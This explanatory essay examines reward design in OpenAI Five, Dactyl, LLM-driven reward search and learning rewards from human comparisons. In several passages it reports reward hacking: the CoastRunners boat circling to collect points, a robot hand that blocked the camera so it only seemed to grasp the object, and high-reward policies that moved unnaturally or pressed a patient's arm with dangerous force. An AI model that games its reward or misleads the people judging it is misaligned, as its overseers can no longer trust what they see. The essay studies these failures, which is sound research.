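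Dactyl's targets were also easier to reach by luck than those in the February 2018 tasks, because its tolerance was 0.4 radians instead of 0.1. A block in a random orientation has about a 1 in 300 chance of being within 0.4 radians of the target, but only about 1 in 19,000 of being within 0.1. At 0.4 radians, a sparse reward might have been enough for PPO to start learning. OpenAI could have tested this by removing the first term and keeping the 5 and the −20, much as it tested Dota with only the reward for winning, but Andrychowicz and colleagues report no such run.

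### The Rubik's cube

Akkaya and colleagues kept the reward from 2018 when they trained the same hand to solve a Rubik's cube. The reward was the reduction in distance to the goal, with 5 added for reaching a goal and −20 for dropping the cube. The distance now also accounted for the position of the cube's faces.

The reward could stay the same because the hand did not have to solve the puzzle. A standard solver program worked out the sequence of moves, and the system gave them to the hand one at a time as goals. Each goal was either a quarter turn of the top face or a flip that brought a different face to the top. The engineers left out turns of the other faces because the top face was far easier for the hand to turn.

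A difficult scramble took 43 goals, made up of 26 face turns and 17 flips. The hand received a bonus after each goal, whereas a reward given only for a solved cube would have come after all 43. By choosing these goals, people supplied much of the guidance that reward shaping normally provides.

In ten trials, the best policy completed at least half of this scramble six times and all of it twice. It had trained for months, gathering about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

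On the block task, policies trained with wide randomization from the start learned much more slowly than a policy whose randomization widened gradually, and wider ranges slowed learning further. Akkaya and colleagues suspect that with a hard enough task and enough randomization, a policy starting from scratch would never learn because it would get too little useful reward. This would happen even though the reward responds to every small turn of the block. Starting with easy environments can therefore serve some of the same purpose as shaping.

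### Later rewards for the same task

Later systems have used rewards with more terms for turning a cube. In *DeXtreme*, Handa, Allshire and colleagues (2022) trained a cheaper, four-fingered robot hand with a reward based on the one for the Shadow hand in Isaac Gym, NVIDIA's robot simulator. MotrixLab's *Shadow Hand Cube Repose*, the documentation for a more recent simulated version of the task, describes a similar reward. In the table, d is again the angle to the target.

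| Term | Dactyl | DeXtreme | MotrixLab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | Reduction in d | 1/(d + 0.1) at every step | 1/(d + 0.1) at every step |
| Distance of the cube from a fixed position | None | −10 per meter at every step | −10 per meter at every step |
| Reaching the target | 5, within 0.4 radians | 250, within 0.1 radians | 2, within 0.1 radians |
| Dropping the cube | −20 | None listed | 0, but the episode ends |
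| Size of the action, squared | None | −0.001 | −0.0002 |
| Change in the joints' target positions, squared | None | −0.25 | None |
| Speed of the joints, squared | None | −0.003 | None |

Dactyl rewards progress toward the target orientation, while the other two systems reward being close to it. A hand that keeps the cube motionless earns nothing from Dactyl's first term. In DeXtreme, the same hand earns 0.43 per step if the cube is 2.2 radians from the target, 2 at 0.4 radians and 5 at 0.1 radians.

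A reward for closeness can make it worthwhile to stop short of the target. In DeXtreme, a hand that kept the cube 0.11 radians from the target, just outside the range for the bonus, would collect about 4.8 per step and match the bonus of 250 in 53 steps. The bonus therefore has to be large to make reaching the target worthwhile, especially as the next target will probably be far away and bring a lower reward per step. In practice, holding the cube at that angle would be difficult. Handa and colleagues also give the threshold for a new target as 0.4 radians in their description of the task, but 0.1 in their table of rewards.

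MotrixLab can use a bonus of only 2 because the target stays in place when the hand first reaches it. While the hand holds the cube within 0.1 radians of the target, it keeps earning at least 7 per step, minus small penalties, until a counter reaches 50. According to the documentation, the episode then ends. This could create an incentive to avoid finishing, since the hand would lose the rewards for the remaining steps.

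These rewards have little need for a drop penalty. The orientation term is always at least 0.31 per step, which exceeds the position penalty as long as the cube stays within 3 centimeters of its fixed target position. Almost every step with the cube in the hand therefore gives a positive reward, which the policy loses if it drops the cube. In Dactyl, holding the block gives no reward, so without the −20 drop penalty an untrained policy would lose nothing by dropping it.

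DeXtreme's reward includes a position term and penalties on movement, which Dactyl's designers had left out or handled outside the reward. The movement penalties are small. If all 16 joints of the hand change their target positions by 0.1 radians in one step, the penalty is 0.04, less than a tenth of the reward for a cube 2.2 radians from its target orientation. Even with these penalties, Handa and colleagues had to filter the commands to keep the motors' cables from burning.

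They also kept OpenAI's automatic domain randomization and its γ of 0.998, a value they found essential for training networks with memory. Isaac Gym's simpler networks had used 0.99, which makes the horizon five times shorter in steps.

Handa and colleagues report that their camera-based policies did better than OpenAI's and about as well as OpenAI's policies with motion tracking, but they caution that the results aren't directly comparable because the hardware differed. The different rewards also make comparison harder. A fair test of the rewards would train the same hand in the same simulator with each one and count consecutive successes.

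Researchers still use the sparse version of the task. *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (2025) tests its method on the Shadow hand with a reward of 0 for success and −1 otherwise. The learner gets a few demonstrations instead of a shaped reward.

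## How much work the rewards took and where they failed

OpenAI's staff wrote the Dota reward once, at the start of the project, using what they knew about the game. Berner and colleagues report that the team made minor tweaks when the game changed, and that its first choice of what to reward "worked fairly well". By June 2018 the team had adjusted the weights only a handful of times. The rest of the system took far more work, as OpenAI changed the network or the game environment more than twenty times in ten months and needed special tools each time to keep the agent from losing skill.

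The Dota reward seems to have taken less trial and error than researchers usually describe in reward design, but the published list of changes to OpenAI Five is incomplete. It omits minor changes, such as improvements to the reward weights, so it doesn't show how many of these there were. By 2019 the team had made at least one large change, exempting the reward for winning from the time weighting.

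OpenAI also had little opportunity to try other weights. It lacked the resources for separate training runs to test its settings, and a new set of weights would have needed a long run to show its effect. Apart from the run rewarded only for winning and a test without one penalty, Berner and colleagues report no experiments on the event weights. The claim that the reward worked fairly well is therefore based on an agent trained with it beating the world champions. Different weights might have produced an equally strong agent with less computation, or a better one.

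The reward was also quick to write because Dota players had long judged how a game is going by numbers such as net worth, kills, deaths and last hits, which the game's software reports directly. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that its reward consisted mostly of such measures. OpenAI had staff who knew Dota well, and it had already trained its one-against-one bot on a shaped reward.

Andrychowicz and colleagues describe Dactyl's reward in two sentences of their main text and give no history of earlier versions. They used OpenAI Five's training code unchanged and found that PPO needed little tuning. The long manual work went into randomizing the simulator. Several of the designers had already tested a reward of the same form on a simulated robot arm in 2017 and seen it fail.

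### Decisions left to scripts

OpenAI Five's reward did not have to teach the whole game, because hand-written scripts made some of the decisions.

| Decision | Rule in matches | Variation during training |
|---|---|---|
| Which spell to improve at each level | A fixed order for each hero | Random departures from the order |
| Which lasting items to buy | A fixed sequence for each hero | Random deletions, and insertions of items that people often buy for that hero |
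| Which single-use items to buy | Replace each one after use, until a set point in the game | None described |
| Which six items to keep ready for use | Roughly, the most valuable ones | None described |
| Where to send the courier | A set of fixed rules | None described |

The item sequences and courier rules came from the scripted player that OpenAI had built as an early opponent. Berner and colleagues thank a writer of Dota guides for his item builds. The random insertions followed the frequencies in human games and were the only part of the system that used data from human play.

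Choosing items is hard to learn from rewards, since a purchase may not help until many minutes later, and then only in combination with other items. The scripts removed this problem. If the policy had chosen its own items, the designers might have needed more entries in the reward table or more rounds of revision. Berner and colleagues believe the agent could eventually have played better without the scripts, but they saw no need to remove them once it was beating the best human players.

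Buyback lets a dead hero pay gold to return to the game at once. A script handled it until December 2018, when OpenAI gave the decision to the policy. In an early attempt, the policy used buyback worse than the script had, and it started adapting its whole strategy to games in which everyone misused buyback. The team then let the policy control buyback in a share of training games that rose slowly from zero. The agent sometimes learned very quickly never to use other new actions, so it never discovered the rare situations in which they helped.

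Writing the reward took little work, but this depended on expert work on other parts of the system. OpenAI's Dota experts put their knowledge of the game into the item sequences, the list of permitted actions and the network's inputs, as well as the reward table.

### Five heroes in one lane

At one stage of the project, the agents developed a habit of staying together in one lane and fighting anyone who came. The map has three lanes, the paths creeps walk between the two bases. Five heroes in one lane win fights there but lose the gold and experience available in the other two. Berner and colleagues describe this as a local minimum with higher short-term reward and lower long-term reward.

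By that description, heroes that spread out would have earned more of the same reward, so the event weights were not the problem. PPO had converged on a policy that small changes could not easily improve. A single hero that left the group would have weakened its team in the next fight, and it probably hadn't yet learned to earn much alone. The discount horizon may have contributed. Berner and colleagues don't give the horizon at that stage, but the run that beat OG started with a 60-second horizon, which gives almost no weight to gold several minutes away.

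OpenAI responded by adding a lane penalty to the reward. At the start of each training game, the code randomly assigned each hero to some of the lanes. Until a randomly chosen time, the hero lost 0.15 points for each second it spent outside them, the equivalent of losing 25 gold. A hero needed an extra 1,500 gold to offset a minute in the wrong lane. Before time weighting, the penalty for that minute was 9 points, compared with a reward of 5 for winning the game.

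A penalty this large could have damaged the agent's play, since a randomly chosen lane is often the wrong one. OpenAI limited the damage by giving the network each hero's assignment as an input, so that the policy could learn to adapt its play to the assignment. In matches, the assignment allowed every hero into all three lanes, so the penalty never applied.

The team later trained agents with and without lane assignments and found that the assignments made little difference. Berner and colleagues conclude that the penalty may not have been necessary in the end. It may still have helped when OpenAI introduced it, because the agent, the training scale and the settings had all changed by the time of the test. OpenAI had to remove the penalty, one of 21 entries in the final table, to find out that it had little effect on learning. The team did not report the same test for each of the other entries.

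OpenAI solved a similar problem with Roshan, a powerful neutral monster, by changing the training games rather than adding a penalty. Early agents were too weak to kill Roshan, and by the time they were strong enough they had learned never to go near it. A larger reward for killing it would not have helped, because the agents never tried. The team set Roshan's health to a random value between zero and full in each training game, so that weak heroes could sometimes kill it.

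### Errors in the code and the settings

In June 2018, shortly after OpenAI Five had beaten several amateur teams, OpenAI disclosed that its training code had contained serious bugs. One gave heroes a large negative reward for reaching level 25. The published list of reward weights does not include this penalty. Heroes level up by gaining experience, which the reward function otherwise encouraged.

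The agent could win anyway because few games lasted long enough for the bug to matter. The four matches at OpenAI's internal event on 6 June 2018 lasted between 15 and 32 minutes, and two ended when the human team surrendered. Heroes rarely reach level 25 that early. In longer training games, the penalty would have discouraged heroes from gaining experience as they approached that level, but it affected both sides equally in self-play, so neither gained an advantage.

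OpenAI compared the original run with a new one in which it had fixed this and several other bugs, including rare crashes during training. The team fixed the bugs together, so the comparison doesn't show how much the level-25 penalty had hurt performance. Beating good players is weak evidence that a reward is correct, because a bug in the reward function can make an agent a little worse in situations that testers seldom see, without stopping the program or producing obviously strange play.

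Dactyl's designers made a comparable mistake in a different part of their system when they accidentally left the block's current orientation out of the policy's inputs. This made little difference, since the policy also received the rotation between the block and the target. In both projects, training was robust enough to work despite an error, which helps performance but makes errors harder to find.

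Other setbacks came from the learning algorithm's settings. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the network's weights, and the team changed it repeatedly in the last days before a tournament in August 2018, hoping for a sudden improvement. OpenAI Five lost both its games there. Berner and colleagues conclude that people under time pressure are bad at choosing such settings and that automated systems should do it. The loss of skill after agents began using the Divine Rapier, discussed earlier, is harder to classify because it may have come from the noise in the reward, the low team spirit or the timing.

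### A better agent with the same reward

While debugging a failed change to the network, a team member set 128 of its parameters to zero, and the resulting agent won about 55% of its games against the unchanged version. These parameters were left over from the early experiment with random team spirit and no longer carried any information about the game. Changing them in random directions always made the agent worse.

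Berner and colleagues believe training missed the improvement because the shaped reward stayed about the same. PPO optimizes for reward, so it does not favor a change that wins more games without earning more reward.

The size of the reward for winning makes this plausible. A team that wins 55% of its games and loses 45% receives an average of 0.55 × 5 − 0.45 × 5 = 0.5 per hero from wins and losses. At minute 40, a hero can earn 0.5 by collecting about 640 gold more than the average opponent. A slightly worse record on gold, health or towers would cancel the gain from winning, and even if it didn't, a difference of 0.5 would be hard to notice in the noise of a long game.

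This is the clearest case in either project of a fault in the reward itself. Two versions of the agent ranked differently on the shaped reward than on the real goal, or at least the reward did not distinguish them when the goal did. The loss was small. If 8.3 TrueSkill points correspond to an 80% win rate, a 55% win rate corresponds to about 1.2 points, less than the roughly 2-point difference OpenAI found between identical training runs.

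The explanation is also incomplete. The 128 numbers were inputs to a layer with its own adjustable constants, so training could have produced exactly the same behavior by changing those constants. The flat reward may explain why it didn't, but it doesn't explain why zero was a better value than others. OpenAI could have tested this by continuing training with a larger reward for winning and checking whether the network moved toward the better version. Berner and colleagues report no such test.

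### Creep blocking and style of play

The one-against-one bot had a special reward for creep blocking, an opening technique in which a hero slows its own creeps by walking in front of them. The technique is a natural candidate for such a reward because its benefit is indirect. Slower creeps meet the enemy's creeps closer to the hero's own tower, where the hero is safer. Later, a team member left a two-against-two model training while he was on vacation to see how much more it would improve. When he came back, it had learned to block creeps without any reward for doing so.

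OpenAI listed this in 2018 among its surprising findings. Like the runs rewarded only for winning, it suggests that more training can replace some of the shaping. But the comparison was accidental, and OpenAI gave no figures for how well the model blocked or how much longer it had trained. The two-against-two model probably still had the other shaped rewards, such as those for last hits, which are easier to earn when the creeps meet in a safe place. It may have needed those rewards to discover blocking.

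Berner and colleagues acknowledge that the shaped reward probably influenced the agent's style, and some of the behavior they and OpenAI observed is consistent with the reward table. In June 2018 the agent gave a lot of early gold and experience to support heroes, which human teams usually leave poor. The table gives the same reward for a unit of gold whichever hero collects it, and the time weighting makes that reward larger early in the game. The final agent also used single-use items and spells with long recharge times more readily than people do, who tend to save them for a better opportunity. The table has no penalty for using either.

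Other explanations are possible. A script replaced each single-use item after the agent used it, so saving these items mattered less. The agent's style also changed during training while the reward table stayed nearly the same. A convincing test would compare the shaped agent's style with that of an equally strong agent trained only on wins, but OpenAI never trained a win-only agent to that level.

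In Dota, a shaped reward's influence on playing style is a fault only if the resulting style wins less often. According to OpenAI, players learned from the one-against-one bot's fast-paced play, and many professionals practiced against it. Many tasks outside games have no measure like win rate to show whether an unusual style is a mistake.

### How other researchers design rewards

Studies of reward design suggest that researchers rarely write a reward only once. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox et al., 2021) examined ten papers that used reinforcement learning to train self-driving systems. Knox and colleagues asked the researchers how they had designed their rewards and received answers for eight of the papers. In all eight cases, the researchers had used some form of trial and error. They wrote the reward as a weighted sum of several measures, then changed the weights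 or the measures by hand until the system learned to drive satisfactorily.

The study covers only eight papers in one field, and the suspicion that the practice is common elsewhere is based on informal conversations. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth et al., 2023) supports that suspicion with a larger survey, in which 92% of 24 experts in reinforcement learning had used trial and error to design their most recent reward.

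Trial and error takes time and risks overfitting, which means that the reward works worse with algorithms or settings other than those its designer used. Booth and colleagues confirmed in computational experiments that this happens. They then watched experts design rewards under controlled conditions that imitated their normal work, and again found signs of overfitting. Comparing algorithms with such a reward would favor the one its designer tuned it on.

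OpenAI Five's reward is probably less overfit than most. The same reward table, with small changes, trained agents with horizons from 60 to 840 seconds, team spirit from 0.3 to 1, and several network and batch sizes. But the team tried other algorithms early in the project, including Q-learning and evolutionary methods, and kept PPO because it was the first to show progress. If those trials used the shaped reward, OpenAI may have chosen the algorithm to suit the reward.

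Booth and colleagues also describe a common error among experts, who set the reward for each action in each situation by judging how good that action was on its own. A reinforcement learning algorithm maximizes the sum of rewards over a whole episode, so individually sensible rewards can add up to the wrong goal, as with the bicycle that received a bonus for riding in circles.

The OpenAI staff worked in a similar way, listing events that Dota players generally consider good or bad. They avoided the worst consequences by also deciding how the rewards should be totaled. They subtracted the other team's rewards, reduced the rewards for killing heroes so that gold would not count twice, and exempted the win from the time weighting. These decisions required an understanding of reinforcement learning as well as Dota.

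Incomplete reporting makes errors harder to spot. Only one of the ten driving papers fully specified its reward function, discount factor, conditions for ending an episode and time step length. Knox and colleagues got the missing details for the other nine by writing to their authors. They also developed eight simple checks for reward functions and found that flaws were common in the published ones. OpenAI's papers on both projects give all four kinds of information, but the two lists of Dota weights disagree on the sign of the last-hit reward, and OpenAI's 2018 announcement mentions assists (help in killing an enemy hero), which neither list includes.

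A designer can look for such flaws without a full training run. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure that compares a person's preferences between sets of behavior with those implied by a reward function. For Dota, experts could watch recordings and choose the better-played ones, and the designer could check whether the table gave those more reward. The measure can mislead the designer if the person's answers don't reflect what the person wants.

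### Reward code written by language models

Since 2023, researchers have also used language models to do the trial and error. The idea requires a distinction that Singh and colleagues introduced in 2009 between the reward, which the agent learns from, and the fitness, which is the designer's own measure of success. The designer wants the reward R that maximizes

F(A(R)),

where A(R) is the policy that training produces from R, and F is the fitness of that policy. For OpenAI Five the fitness would be the win rate against a fixed set of opponents, and for Dactyl the number of successes in a row. In the case of the 128 zeroed parameters, the fitness of the agent rose while its reward did not.

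*Eureka* (2023), by Ma, Liang and colleagues, gives a language model a description of the task and the program code of the environment, and then repeats a loop:

1. The language model writes several candidate reward functions as code.
2. The system trains a policy with each candidate and measures its fitness.
3. It picks the candidate with the best fitness and writes a report on how its policy did, including how each part of the reward changed during training.
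4. It adds the report to the language model's instructions, and the model writes new candidates.

The system keeps the best reward from all rounds. Nobody has to choose weights by hand, although a person still has to define the fitness.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes one such run, in which a simulated robot arm had to press a button. The language model wrote eight reward functions, and the system trained a policy on each for a million steps. The best policy pressed the button in 89% of attempts and the worst in none. The best reward had separate terms for reaching the button, pressing it and staying centered on it. The language model then revised that reward using the figures for each term.

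Ma and colleagues tested their system on 29 simulated robot tasks, 20 of which used a pair of Shadow hands, the type of hand in Dactyl. Its rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of the tasks. They also taught a simulated Shadow hand to spin a pen by making the training harder in stages. These results are all from simulation, and learning in simulation was the easier part of Dactyl. Later work extends the search to the range of simulated conditions, the randomization that took Dactyl's engineers months.

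The time needed to search for a good reward depends on how long each candidate takes to train. In Dactyl's simulator without randomization, a policy learned to turn the block in 1.5 hours, so training 40 candidates one after another would take two and a half days. With full randomization, each candidate would take 50 hours and the search nearly three months.

For Dota, a small training run took about a week and used 128 GPUs and 6,400 processor cores. Eight runs at a time would need 1,024 GPUs and 51,200 cores, as many as Rerun used, and five rounds would take five weeks, compared with about two months for Rerun. The search would also pick rewards that work well in the first week of training, which are not necessarily the best for a strong agent. For example, in OpenAI's test of team spirit, the setting that was fastest for beginners was not the fastest later.

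By 2026 the loop had many variations. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, reimplemented 14 published methods in a common framework and compared six of them with equal amounts of training. REvolve, which keeps a population of rewards and evolves them, did best on three of the four groups of tasks. The other five methods performed about equally well. Improvements shrank in later rounds, probably because most of the rewards were weighted sums and the language models mainly adjusted the weights. Human designers in the driving study had done much the same.

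The researchers also switched 30 features of these methods on and off, and only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the policy that scored highest on its own reward during training, instead of the last version;
- giving the language model a summary of the results;
- judging candidates by success at the task;
- showing the language model the last four rounds of its work.

The researchers then built two new methods from simple features, and these ranked first and second across 21 tasks. They had developed the methods partly on some of the same tasks, but the ranking held without those tasks.

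Some policies earned high rewards while moving unnaturally. Two of the researchers watched recordings of the trained policies and rated whether each had completed its task and whether it had done so naturally. On tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote two simple programs that earned similar rewards for walking or crawling by hopping backward or rocking in place. People had written these reference rewards by hand, so a system that uses them to measure fitness is affected by their faults, however well its language model writes rewards.

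In another task, a robot had to scratch a patient's itching arm. One policy scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the arm with a force of more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. The policy did poorly on the benchmark's separate reward based on human preferences.

Raters might have given Dactyl's pinch grip with the thumb and little finger a low score for naturalness, but it suited the robot's hand, so unnatural behavior is not always a fault. The two raters agreed much less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about completion (0.83), which makes naturalness hard to add to an automatic measure. Two raters from the research team are also too few to show how other people would judge.

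Some methods replace the measure of fitness with a second model that rates images of the policy's behavior by how well it did the task. This removes the last hand-written formula, but the model can judge only what the images show. They can show that a button has moved, but not how hard a robot is pressing on a patient's arm. The people who rated recordings for *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* had the same difficulty. Their ratings of completion correlated closely with the benchmark's scores for robot arms (0.78), but only weakly for robots assisting patients (0.36) and for humanoids (0.26).

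The researchers also found that some task descriptions were wrong and that some camera angles hid the relevant part of the scene from the rating model. Human inspection revealed the camera problem, and the researchers re-recorded the scenes from better angles.

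## Rewards learned from human comparisons

Instead of writing a reward function, engineers can ask people to judge the agent's behavior and train a model to predict their judgments. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the best-known version of this method in June 2017, a year before OpenAI announced OpenAI Five and Dactyl, so those projects' rewards did not prompt it. Their paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017), cites research on learning from human ratings and rankings that goes back to 2011. It gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of goals that are hard to write down.

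OpenAI says its first Dota agent beat scripted opponents in March 2017, but the June paper does not mention the game.

### The boat race

Six months earlier, OpenAI had suggested human feedback as a remedy for faulty rewards. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, published on 21 December 2016, describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would say the goal is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for getting around the course. OpenAI assumed that an agent with a high score would also race well.

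The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way around the track, yet it scored 20% more than human players on average. Scoring highly on the reward as written without doing what its designers wanted is called reward hacking.

OpenAI suggested three remedies. The agent could imitate human players, people could rate its attempts, or it could infer a sensible goal from many similar games. OpenAI thought a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. It also warned that a reward computed by a neural network could have regions of high reward that correspond to no reasonable goal.

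CoastRunners is a weaker argument for human feedback than it first appears, because a program can easily check whether a boat has finished the race. The agent failed because it was rewarded for the game score, which was a poor proxy for that goal. OpenAI could instead have rewarded the boat's finishing position, or used a potential based on its distance along the track.

DeepMind (2020) described the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it wasn't potential-based. This analysis is reasonable, but OpenAI described the points in 2016 as a misspecified reward. They were the game's own score, and OpenAI had not added them to speed up learning.

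Like the boat agent, OpenAI Five could keep collecting the same kind of reward, since new creeps arrive throughout a Dota game. However, a team that only collected gold from creeps would eventually lose to an opponent that attacked its base, whereas the boat agent had no opponent to stop its circling.

### Links between the projects

Some of the same people worked on both lines of research. The contributors listed in OpenAI's June 2018 announcement of OpenAI Five include Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper; Jack Clark, who co-wrote the CoastRunners post; and John Schulman, who is known for PPO. The announcement says that a good reward helps exploration, but it doesn't discuss learning the reward from people.

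Schulman later led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT. In an interview with Manke for UC Berkeley, he traced ChatGPT's training method to the 2017 paper and later work on summaries, and did not mention Dota. On the podcast TalkRL in 2022, he said that researchers usually write the reward function for a benchmark in code, but that in real use people have to look at what the AI did and decide whether it was good. OpenAI Five fits his description of a benchmark, although he didn't name it.

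Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on the podcast Cheeky Pint that the Dota project was where OpenAI first really saw the scaling hypothesis at work. The hypothesis is that existing methods keep improving with more computing power.

*jsevillamol's Shortform*, a later forum post, notes that OpenAI Five played well despite a seriously buggy reward function. This is evidence against the view that optimization amplifies small errors in a goal, though jsevillamol calls it "hardly conclusive". The evidence is even weaker because the known reward bug, a penalty for reaching level 25, affected few games.

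### Fitting a reward to people's choices

The 2017 method trains two neural networks. One is the policy, and the other is a reward model, which takes what the agent observes and does and outputs a reward for each step. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the predicted reward.
2. The system selects pairs of clips of the agent's behavior, each one to two seconds long. A person picks the better clip, calls them equal, or says that they can't be compared.
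3. The system trains the reward model to predict these choices.

As the policy improves, the new clips show behavior that the reward model has not seen before, and people's choices correct its predictions.

Let R₁ be the sum of the predicted rewards over all the steps of clip 1, and R₂ the same sum for clip 2. The model's probability that a person will prefer clip 1 is

P₁ = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂)).

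The probability for clip 2 is P₂ = 1 − P₁. P₁ depends only on the difference between the two sums. It is 50% if they are equal, 73% if clip 1's sum is higher by 1, and 95% if it is higher by 3. Chess rating systems similarly convert the difference between two players' ratings into a chance of winning.

Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the loss

−Σ [μ₁ ln P₁ + μ₂ ln P₂],

where the sum runs over all the pairs people have compared. If the person chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If the person chose clip 2, the values are reversed, and for a tie both are ½. The system discards pairs that the person couldn't compare.

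Suppose the model predicts a total reward of 1.5 for a clip of a robot walking and 0.5 for a clip of it falling over. It then gives the walking clip a 73% chance of being preferred. If the person chooses walking, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the person chooses falling, the loss is 1.31, and training raises the predicted reward for the falling clip relative to the walking one.

People sometimes make mistakes, so the method assumes that 10% of answers are random. The probability becomes 0.9P₁ + 0.05, which is never below 5%, so a single wrong answer adds at most about 3 to the loss.

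People's choices don't determine the overall level of the reward. Adding 10 to the reward for every step wouldn't change the predicted probability of any choice, because the two clips in a pair have the same length. The code therefore shifts the predicted rewards to an average of zero and scales them to a fixed standard deviation.

Although people judge whole clips, the reward model gives a reward for each step. If people tend to choose clips in which the robot leans forward, the model learns to give more reward for steps where it does. With enough comparisons, it learns which moments in the clips matter. This produces a dense reward, like the one in OpenAI Five's table, but nobody has to choose the weights.

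The system trains three reward models on different samples of the choices and averages their predictions. It draws ten times as many pairs as it needs and shows people the ones the models disagree on most. In some tasks, selecting pairs this way worked worse than selecting them at random.

Contractors did most of the judging, following short written instructions for each task. For the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, they were told to prefer the clip where the robot stood upright, then the one where its center was higher, and to break ties by its speed to the right. A hand-written reward would have needed a weight for each of these criteria. In effect, the researchers put their knowledge of the task into the instructions instead.

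### Results on robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues first tested the method on tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the agent but used to measure its performance. They then tried behaviors that had no reward function.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
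| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most games; better than the true reward on Enduro; never got past the first level of Qbert |
| Backflips by a simulated one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Running on one leg, by a simulated robot | 800 | Learned the behavior |
| Staying level with other cars in Enduro, a driving game | About 1,300 | Stayed almost level for much of the time, but changes in the background confused it |

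Each comparison took three to five seconds on average, so the tests on existing tasks needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time each. On the Atari games, people viewed clips covering about 0.5% of the agent's experience. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing cost about $25.

The researchers also ran the method with comparisons from a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. The program's comparisons were usually somewhat more useful than human ones. On most Atari games, 5,500 human comparisons did about as well as 3,300 from the program. The human results are less certain because each comes from a single training run, while the others are averages of three or five runs.

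In three cases, the learned reward worked better than the true one, or human choices worked better than the artificial judge's:

- On the robot tasks, the average result with 1,400 comparisons from the artificial judge was slightly better than training directly on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned to reward behavior that usually leads to high reward later, which gives the agent earlier feedback.
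- On the Ant task, human comparisons worked much better than artificial ones, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer an upright robot. The true reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful.
- In Enduro, agents learning from the score rarely discover how to pass other cars by acting at random. Human judges tended to prefer clips that showed any progress toward passing, and the agent learned faster from this than from the score.

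In all three cases, the advantage probably came from shaping. The last two suggest that people are good at recognizing progress even when they aren't asked to express it as a formula.

The backflip is the only task for which OpenAI reported how long both approaches took. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) says that it took less than an hour of a person's time to give the feedback, while the simulated robot gathered about 70 hours of experience. The researchers then spent two hours writing a reward function by hand:

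backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint effort + 0.05 × backward speed).

The hand-written reward also produced backflips, but OpenAI judged them much less elegant. Its formula has no term for landing upright, which people could easily see and prefer. This is limited evidence about labor, though, because it covers one task, and the researchers themselves gave the feedback and judged the results. The hour also excludes the time spent building the system that collected and learned from the comparisons.

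### How the learned reward failed

When Christiano and colleagues collected all the human feedback at the start of training, the agents sometimes behaved strangely. In Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies.

*Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's account of the project, explains that without new feedback the reward model has to estimate the reward in situations nobody has judged. If the estimate is too high, the policy learns to seek out those situations. Continued feedback corrects the estimates, because people soon see the clips of endless rallies and choose other clips instead.

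In the other failure, OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, but the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to people to be grasping it. The reward model correctly predicted that people would approve. More comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the mistake, so OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

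Judges can reward only what they can see in the clips. The robot tasks originally penalized large torques (turning forces at the joints), but Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty because the torques were not visible. Dactyl's engineers would have faced the same problem with commands that damage the hand, but they filtered the commands instead. Judges also can't always tell the purpose of an action from a short clip, which may explain why human feedback didn't work for Qbert.

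### The argument for learned rewards

The argument for replacing hand-written rewards with learned ones has five steps:

1. Designers can't write an exact formula for many goals.
2. They therefore reward a measurable proxy, and the agent may increase the proxy without achieving the goal.
3. People can recognize good behavior even when they can't define it.
4. A reward model trained on their judgments will represent the goal better than the proxy does.
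5. This takes little human work.

In both OpenAI Five and Dactyl, a program could measure success. Berner and colleagues state OpenAI Five's goal as maximizing the probability of beating professional players, and a program can tell who won a game. Dactyl had to turn a block to a target orientation, and a program can compute the angle between the block's current orientation and the target. Both teams added other rewards to speed up learning, not because they couldn't define success.

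No formula can reliably detect when a written summary gets the main point wrong. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (OpenAI, 2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues note that researchers often score summaries with ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a person. They call it a rough proxy for quality. A summary can share many words with the reference and still get the main point wrong.

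The second step does apply to Dota. The agent won more games after OpenAI set 128 of its parameters to zero, while its shaped reward stayed about the same. The team could discover this because it could count wins. Researchers who train a model to write summaries can't do that, so they have to ask people to judge the summaries again.

The third step depends on how much of the result people can see. OpenAI Five makes only 15 decisions in a two-second clip. A Dota expert could see that a hero landed a last hit or lost health, but could rarely tell whether its position would help win the game ten minutes later. The expert would probably judge the clips by the same events OpenAI's staff had already put in their table. Longer clips would show more, but Christiano and colleagues found them less useful per second watched.

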